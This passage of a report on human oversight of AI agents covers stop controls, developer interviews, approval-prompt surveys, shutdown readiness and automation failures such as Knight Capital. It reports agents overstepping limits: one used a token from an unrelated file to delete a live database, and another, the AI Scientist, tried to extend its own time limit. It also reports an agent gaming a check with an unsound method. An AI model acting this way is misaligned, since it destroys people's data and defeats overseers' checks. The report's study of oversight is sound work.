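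Usage data provide little evidence about oversight if the product gives people no way to intervene. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They also asked the developers for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

| What the documentation describes | Products |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of the 30 |
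| No way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx, n8n |
| No means for the user to get involved during a task | Browser Use, Perplexity Comet |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | Five products, including ChatGPT Agent and Opera Neon |

Browser Use and Comet operate websites for the user, where a wrong click can buy something or send a message. Other browser agents ask for approval before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Command-line coding agents generally ask before editing files or running commands, while ordinary chat assistants finish one set of actions and wait for the next message.

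Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a documented stop button may work too slowly to help, and a product may have a stop button that its documentation doesn't mention. Developers may have changed their products since the end of 2025.

On six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, an agent can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and run with nobody involved. The documentation for many business products doesn't make clear whether anyone can monitor an individual run. Some products only let the customer stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so an overseer may have to interrupt all the other agents to stop one that is misbehaving.

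## Interviews and fieldwork with people who supervise agents

Researchers have started to ask users directly about what usage records leave out, such as why someone switched off the prompts, and in one laboratory they have observed the work themselves.

### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review.

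Control in advance means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer maintained a file that explained the project's code to the agent, and another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little real control over what the agent did, and one was using an agent that another team had set up.

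In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent writes the code, often by splitting the job into small pieces that the developer can test separately. One developer learned to do this after an agent left to work alone made an important technical decision in one part of the project, lost track of it hours later, and decided differently elsewhere. It is hard to know how much detail to give. If a developer asks for a route from X to Y with a break at T, the agent may write a program that always stops at T, when a good programmer would have let the user set the length of the stop.

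Most of the developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who looked at it mostly skimmed. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers didn't need to watch because the tasks were small. That fits the usage data, in which the median turn lasted less than a minute, but it also means we can learn little from the interviews about how people supervise runs of several hours.

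The developers talked most about later review, and how much they did depended on the code. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code, so a change that takes 20 minutes to read and three attempts to get right would require an hour of reading.

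Seventeen interviews are enough to discover common practices. If one developer in five does something and would mention it, a random sample of 17 has a 98% chance of including at least one such person. For a practice that only one in fifty follows, the chance is 29%. A sample this small gives poor estimates of proportions. If 5 of the 17 report a habit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 56%. This sample also wasn't random, because recruitment began with the researchers' professional contacts. Most participants worked at companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered.

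### Shortcuts in later review

Faced with more material than they could read, the developers used four shortcuts.

Many supervisors treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One read the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. This saves most of the reading, but a plan can't include decisions the agent makes later. The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit only after its experiments had run over, so a plan written beforehand would probably not have included the attempt.

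Others relied on tests. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the tests. In the experiment with hidden defects described earlier, programmers usually failed to fix code that passed its tests but broke a requirement. Some developers also have the agent write the tests, so the tests may repeat a misunderstanding in the code.

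A third shortcut was to skim the agent's summaries, the names of new functions, or a few important files. For large changes, one developer had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. A diagram can reveal a missing component, but it comes from the same agent whose work the developer is checking.

Developers tended to trust the agent when the work was beyond their expertise. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail on the same cases. In the latter case, checking with a second agent adds nothing.

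Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right for a prototype, where a missed error does little harm. For code that handles payments, a deployer would want to know how many errors people miss when they use each shortcut, which interviews can't measure.

### Why people approve without reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked specifically about approval prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them working in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. They then surveyed 115 practitioners recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, which allowed more than one answer.

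| What respondents said about approval prompts | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

The interviewees gave several reasons for not reading. Some had seen so many similar requests that they stopped paying attention, and one said there were too many to go through. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline said they tested the code and released it without reading any of it.

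Three interviewees paid less attention because the agent was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. If the sandbox works, they have sensibly moved their effort from reading prompts to setting limits, which is different from giving in to a deadline. A log of approvals would look the same in both cases, which is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of negligence.

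The respondents probably overstated their care. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so the answers evidently depend on how the question is worded. Most testers in Anthropic's trial approved a dangerous command, and although they were different people, their behaviour is some reason to doubt such self-descriptions. In the survey, 33.6% admitted to having become less careful, which Salerno and colleagues think is likely an underestimate.

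About 62% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. But 98% were more willing to approve an action that only reads information. A command that reads stored passwords fits that description, so a rule against sharing sensitive data protects someone only if they recognise what the command will read.

Refusing a request doesn't always settle what the agent may do next either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while it stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to look for another route, so Salerno and colleagues propose letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, "don't read my password file" would be a different instruction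 from "don't do anything that needs my password".

Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, but the agent also changed others. It stayed within its permissions but went beyond the request. An approval prompt for workspace access could not have prevented this, because the interviewee had already granted it.

### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

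Interviewees can describe only the failures they noticed. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team looking for less obvious failures. The team gave agents, including Claude Code and Codex, ordinary laboratory tasks, then checked the records to see whether a scientist would accept the method as well as the answer.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the accepted range, so the file passed the automatic check. When the team traced the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

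Suppose five flies average 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres per second, and the check accepts any answer within 1 of the true mean, 14. An agent that reports one fly's speed as the mean will pass if it picks the middle fly and fail if it picks any other. A reviewer who sees only 14 can't tell luck from a sound method, and the same method may give a wrong answer for the next batch of flies. The single figure also leaves out the variation between flies, which the scientists needed.

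A second task was to label each video frame by whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher could check the data quickly on a graph, where the left and right front legs should move in opposite directions, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong.

This check can't catch every error, though. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code runs without an error message, and the plot looks plausible, with the legs still alternating. If each step and swing lasts ten frames, one label in ten is wrong.

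The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. If they gave few instructions, the agent had to guess what the scientists considered acceptable, but writing many meant the scientists did much of the thinking themselves. In one small trial, the longer prompt also made the agent more expensive to run.

These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often agents take such shortcuts. The team was also unusually well placed to find the shortcuts, because it already knew roughly what the answer should be and its job was to examine the agents' work. A scientist who uses an agent to get a new result has no known answer to compare against and less reason to retrace the steps behind a number that looks right.

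### Losing the skill to supervise

Spotting the single fly took someone who knew how to do the analysis. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice that builds such skills. It leaves them with the tiring job of monitoring and the tasks that designers couldn't automate. Without that practice, they are less prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in, so they need more training than before.

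Skill made a large difference in the hidden-defect experiment too. Most of today's experienced developers learned to program before agents existed, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who start with agents may never acquire the skills to supervise them.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument in a position paper, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on AI get less practice at finding evidence and questioning conclusions, lose track of what the system is doing, and then depend on it more. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who accepts any confident summary teaches the agent to write confident summaries, which would make the next user's job harder even if nobody intended it. Salerno and colleagues similarly argue that when a system learns a user's permission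 preferences, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a considered choice.

Most of the evidence for the loss of skill comes from earlier kinds of tools. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, an experiment that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, and a 1995 study of people who had to take over from an automated system. A doctor who uses AI to examine an image is still carrying out the procedure, which is different from approving an agent's commands. The colonoscopy study was also observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain its results.

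Their evidence about agents consists largely of developers' own accounts, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. These accounts show that people take shortcuts and feel distant from code they didn't write, but not that anyone has become less able to review it. The sources also overlap, because Samir Passi is an author of the interview study, the laboratory fieldwork and the position paper. Salerno and colleagues mention a more direct result from 2026, in which students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. But this result is about how well students understood particular code, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

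Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts, so its overseer has to keep track of a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The reply gives a good reason to think oversight is harder, but it doesn't show that overseers' skills decline.
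- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that no display can fix a working day with too many approvals.
- **Better training will make AI reliable enough not to need oversight.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training based on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

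Supervising might also improve some skills. Someone who reviews code all day gets a lot of practice at reading it, and programmers in the hidden-defect experiment did better after learning how their earlier solutions had turned out. The effect on skills may depend on whether overseers find out about their mistakes. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same people's ability to find errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

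Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. An employee who did this for half a day each week would spend a tenth of their working time without the agent, a modest sacrifice if it keeps them able to recognise a wrong method.

### Who knows how to halt an AI system

Interviews with individual users don't show whether their employers could stop an agent in an emergency. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, asked more than 3,400 practitioners worldwide how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. (ISACA's announcements paraphrase the question.) Of the respondents, 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

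ISACA (2026) published the European results separately. Of the 681 people polled between 6 and 22 February 2026, 59% didn't know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% said they could do so within half an hour.

Respondents who answered "don't know" may work for organisations that do know. An auditor, for example, may have no idea how long a shutdown takes even though the organisation's engineers have practised one. Among the 39% who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. But these were estimates, and "AI system" covers chatbots as well as agents. Blocking staff from a chatbot is much simpler than finding every background task an agent has started. An hour can also be far too long if the agent works quickly.

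Questions about procedures are more informative because respondents don't have to guess a time. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that only 12% had such a process and tested it regularly. ISACA sells training and certificates in AI security, so it benefits from publicising a lack of preparation. Even if the true figure were double, about three quarters of respondents would still be unable to say that their organisation regularly tests a way to stop its AI.

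Human approval before action was more common than a tested shutdown process. In the worldwide poll, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, 26% that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% that humans step in only when alerted. Another 20% didn't know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

Organisations may also be confident in their human oversight before they have fully implemented it. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* (2025) reports an Australian index in which 58% of organisations claimed confidence in their oversight but only 23% had fully implemented it, so at least 35% were confident in oversight that was still incomplete.

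## Failures of conventional automation on networks

About a third of respondents to ISACA's survey believed their organisation could halt an AI system within an hour. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital halted a faulty trading program in about 45 minutes and still lost more than $460 million. The program used no AI. Official investigators and the companies involved have described the worst failures of such conventional automation in detail.

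These failures are a biased sample, because most automation runs without any incident worth writing up. They can show how oversight breaks down, but not how often it does. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, promises a public account only when a problem has a broad and significant impact on customers. If automatic safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 faults within seconds, outsiders would read only about the remaining one, and the safeguards would appear to fail every time.

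### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight normally handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

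In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

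From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but they had trouble working out why. The account held positions from several sources, and the monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy. The tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

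The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest update is a common fix for broken software, but here it left Power Peg on all eight servers, and the extra orders increased.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks and sold $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. At that rate, even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and if the loss grew in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $7 million.

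The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the event. That is easier to see in hindsight, but Knight had also received a more general warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

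According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), losses from the error pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. In addition to the fine, the settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software and risk controls. In July 2013, its parent company combined with another firm, GETCO.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

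Knight's staff were dealing with one faulty program of their own, but in the Flash Crash many firms' programs reacted to one another and nobody could see the whole market. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, investigated jointly. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' findings at length and adds an analysis of individual trades.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order would be completed.

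Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 change hands. If nervous traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program will sell 4,500, even if no new buyers have arrived.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the investigation from inside the SEC. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes while buyers disappeared. Traders had open offers to buy about 100,000 contracts on the morning of May 6, 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The price fell 5% in roughly five minutes.

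At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The safeguard activated if such a chain would move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

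CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing fits. The fund's program also sold its remaining contracts, roughly 40,000, after the pause while the price was rising, so the recovery didn't depend on the fund stopping its sales. But a 5% fall might have attracted buyers anyway, and a single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause.

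An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members worried that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

Trading in individual shares had no common pause, and many shares collapsed after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, including some at a penny a share.

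Berman's colleagues interviewed the firms that had stopped buying. The firms' trading systems had hit limits on risk and losses, and staff couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. At one point, Procter & Gamble was down 23%, and nobody would buy $25 million of its shares at that price. A minute later it was down 36%, and within another five minutes it had risen by more than 25%.

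Each firm had good reason to stop trading when it couldn't trust its data, but together they removed the buyers everyone else was relying on. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. However, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest firms in the E-mini market kept trading in the same pattern as on the previous three days, while slower intermediaries changed their behaviour.

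The crash lasted 36 minutes, and by 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. Finding out what had happened took much longer. The SEC needed three months to assemble the order data for shares because each exchange used its own format. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September as the release date of the full findings, almost five months after the crash.

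### Pre-trade limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

Regulators and firms rely on three kinds of control to stop such failures. One acts on individual orders, one on a firm's connection to the market, and one on the market itself.

**Pre-trade limits** check each order before it leaves the broker. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders with an implausible price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a set amount of money. Suppose a trading group with a $10 million limit holds $7 million of shares, has $2 million of orders waiting, and sends an order for $1.5 million. A proper check adds these up to $10.5 million and rejects the order. Some of Knight's limits ignored waiting orders, so they would have counted only $8.5 million and let it through.

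The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. The firm had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but hardly any on the orders the router sent out. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) describes the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

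The harm that pre-trade limits prevent is hard to measure because rejected orders usually leave no public record. Knight's case is persuasive mainly because even a limit set fifty times too high could have prevented most of the loss.

**Kill switches** cut a program, a trading desk or a whole firm off from the market. They reject new orders and usually cancel those still waiting. A switch can be manual or automatic. Knight had one that automatically cut off some of one trading group's strategies when they lost too much money, but it had nothing similar for the router.

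A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell what it had bought. But if someone had disconnected the router after five minutes instead of 45, the loss would have been about $50 million, assuming it grew steadily. Disconnecting a broker of Knight's size also interrupts its customers' legitimate orders, so it is a hard decision for a technician to make alone. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

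**Circuit breakers** pause trading for everyone. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges tried one that paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. It first covered S&P 500 companies, then around a thousand companies and some funds. By October 2010 it had paused trading in about a dozen stocks. Berman called the trial a success but reported broad support for price bands, which let trading continue within set limits. With a 10% band around a price of $50, for example, nobody could trade below $45 or above $55, so a mistaken sale at one cent would be impossible. The price could also recover without a halt.

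*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested the two methods in a simulated market. They were about equally good at preventing a fall in prices when they used the same price range and time period. Price limits did worse if that period was shorter than the time traders' unfilled orders stayed open, because sell orders piled up at the lower limit. The result favouring circuit breakers applies only to mistaken orders in individual shares, and the traders were computer programs following simple rules.

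Real traders may also rush to sell before a pause begins. The simulation paper cites research in which traders did this as an index approached its limit, so the circuit breaker sometimes caused a sharp fall. *Critical Market Crashes*, a 2003 review, notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 but were still among the countries with the largest losses that year. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Regulators suspended it after it closed the markets on two of its first four trading days.

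None of this evidence separates the effect of a circuit breaker from the reasons people were selling. It does suggest that a pause is most useful when a mistake or a brief shortage of buyers caused the fall. People with lasting reasons to sell will still have them when trading resumes.

### Two programs nobody could switch off

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. The Morris worm spread much faster than he had expected, and no one could pause it centrally the way an exchange can pause its own market. According to the court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

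*Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, estimates that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts worked out how to remove it, and most sites had done so within two days. It did no permanent damage because of how the program was written, not because of the response. The GAO told Congress in *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) that a slightly different program could have caused widespread harm. It also criticised the lack of any central body for internet security, which left the people at each site to find help where they could.

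The DAO, an investment fund that existed as code, was designed to be harder to stop. It ran on Ethereum, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and no one could edit or halt the code. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw to move around $50 million of the fund's money into an account they controlled. People could watch the transfers on the public ledger but had no way to block them.

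The fund's rules delayed withdrawals from the new account for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a version of the software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. For this to work, the people running the network's computers had to install the new version, and in July most of them did.

Some users refused to accept the reversal. Critics objected that influential supporters of the change had put their own money into The DAO and stood to gain (Fortune, 2016). The objectors continued the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's holdings remained largely intact and were worth around $7 million that September. The reversal therefore worked only on the version of the ledger whose users had agreed to it. Without the four-week delay, they would have had little time to agree.

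### When the repair tools fail too

Facebook owned the systems that failed on 4 October 2021 and was free to change them, but it had difficulty reaching them. Facebook (2021) explains that a command run during routine maintenance disconnected all of its data centres, when it should only have measured the capacity of the network between them. An automated check was supposed to stop such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

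A second safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran servers for DNS, the system that turns names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of these sites couldn't reach the data centres, it automatically stopped advertising its DNS servers to the rest of the internet. This makes sense when a single site has a bad connection, because users are better off with another site. This time every site lost its connection, so they all stopped advertising their DNS servers, and nobody could find Facebook's servers.

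Facebook's engineers could no longer reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was also down. Many of their diagnostic tools relied on DNS. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* quotes an employee who told NBC, "Everyone is just sort of standing around." DatacenterDynamics reports that staff were locked out of their offices and that the outage lasted seven hours.

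Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still thinks this security is worth the slower recovery, because break-in attempts are common and outages like this one are rare.

Once the network was back, Facebook's engineers could have caused new failures by restarting everything at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal levels could have overloaded electrical systems. The engineers restored services gradually, as they had practised in drills that simulate the loss of a data centre or a region. They had never simulated the loss of the whole network, and the company said afterwards that it would look for ways to do so.

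At AWS in October 2025, engineers could reach the failed system, but the automation that normally repaired it had stopped working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to programs that update the DNS records for a widely used database service. Three copies of an updating program worked independently, so that the others could continue if one failed. Two of them got in each other's way:

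1. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one, but then ran unusually slowly.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up process deleted that old plan, although it was now in use.

At 11:48 p.m., the database's address record became empty, and the deletion left the system in a state that none of the three copies could correct. Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had applied temporary fixes, which also got important internal tools working again, and by 2:25 they had restored the records by hand.

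Restoring the database did not end the outage. AWS's server-rental service keeps track of its physical machines with leases, and many of these had lapsed while the database was unreachable. The system had to issue so many new leases that requests timed out before it could finish them, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. All the leases were back by 5:28. Customers' servers that were already running before the outage stayed up throughout.

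Later that morning, an automatic health check began removing servers that were working properly, because their network settings had not arrived yet. It put them back when they passed the next check and removed them again when they failed. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., shortly before the outage ended. The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

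For almost three hours, AWS's customers also couldn't open or view support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that looked up customers' accounts returned invalid responses, which blocked legitimate users. The site's designers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid responses.

AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also decided to cap how much capacity a health check can remove from service. A similar cap could have helped Facebook's DNS sites and the trading firms in the Flash Crash. In all three cases, a safeguard withdrew whatever looked unreliable, which works well when one part is faulty but can shut down everything when all the parts look faulty at once.

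### The six cases compared

| Case | Speed of harm | Who noticed | What stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Up to 6,000 computers within hours | Morris and the affected sites | Experts removed it site by site, mostly within two days | The GAO called for a central group for internet security |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 5% fall in about five minutes | Traders, who doubted their data | A five-second automatic pause came just before the recovery | Exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares |
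| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million in about 45 minutes | Senior staff, at the market's opening | Knight stopped the router | Knight paid $12 million and hired a consultant to review its controls |
| The DAO, 2016 | Around $50 million, then a four-week delay | Anyone watching the public ledger | Most of the network installed new software | The ledger split in two |
| Facebook, 2021 | Almost immediate loss of all services | Engineers, who had lost their tools | Engineers repaired the network on site | Facebook planned broader drills |
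| AWS, 2025 | Immediate loss of a database, then further failures | Engineers, who found the cause in 50 minutes | Engineers restored records and leases by hand | AWS disabled the DNS automation and capped automatic removals |

The automatic measures that helped were simple. The exchange's pause depended on a price and The DAO's delay on a length of time, while an enforced limit at Knight would have depended on an amount of money. None required anyone to understand what had gone wrong, so they could work faster than a person. They could also be triggered by the wrong cause and still be useful, since a needless five-second pause does little harm.

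People had to do the work that depended on the cause of each failure. They found the faults, decided in what order to restart services, and switched off safeguards that were doing damage. They also had to settle disputes that had no technical answer, such as whether to return The DAO investors' money when doing so meant altering a ledger that was supposed to be unalterable.

AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to identify the source of the first failure, slightly longer than Knight took to stop its router. For AWS, most of the harm in that time was lost service, which ended once engineers repaired the system, while Knight was making trades it couldn't reverse. Diagnosing the fault as quickly as AWS did wouldn't have helped Knight unless something had first cut off the router.

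Preparation also seems to have mattered. Facebook's engineers had rehearsed a large restart, and services came back without further widespread failures. AWS had no procedure for recovering its leases and needed three hours to do it. Knight's staff, who had no rules for such an incident, spread the fault to seven more servers. These are only three cases, and the failures differed in difficulty. But the part of Facebook's outage that went well was the restart, which its drills had covered, although they had not covered the loss of its network.

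## Incidents involving AI agents

Official investigators reconstructed what happened at Knight Capital. But most accounts of failures by AI agents come from the people who lost data, the companies involved and reporters, and those accounts often conflict.

### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nine seconds later,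 the live database and the backups stored in the same place were gone.

Crane, who founded PocketOS, contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and the best copy he could restore himself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

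Some accounts cover only the deletion. The OECD's incident tracker entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". But Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane.

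Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. So a usable copy apparently existed all along, and much of the outage was spent reaching someone who could restore it.

Nobody could have stopped the agent in nine seconds, so the outcome depended on what PocketOS and Railway had set up beforehand. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token worked for everything in the account. A token that allowed only domain changes would have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that Railway didn't offer tokens limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, such as those limited to a single project, but concedes that the setup process made the broadest kind the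 easiest to create.

A delay would also have helped. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, but it carried out commands sent directly by software at once. With the same delay for both, the reaction window would have been two days instead of nine seconds, and Crane had raised the alarm within ten minutes. Railway added the delay a few days later. It is also separating backups from the volumes they copy, according to Railway's *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*

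An approval prompt might have made less difference, because the command identified the volume only by a code. Someone reading it could have seen that it would delete something, but not that it would delete the live database.

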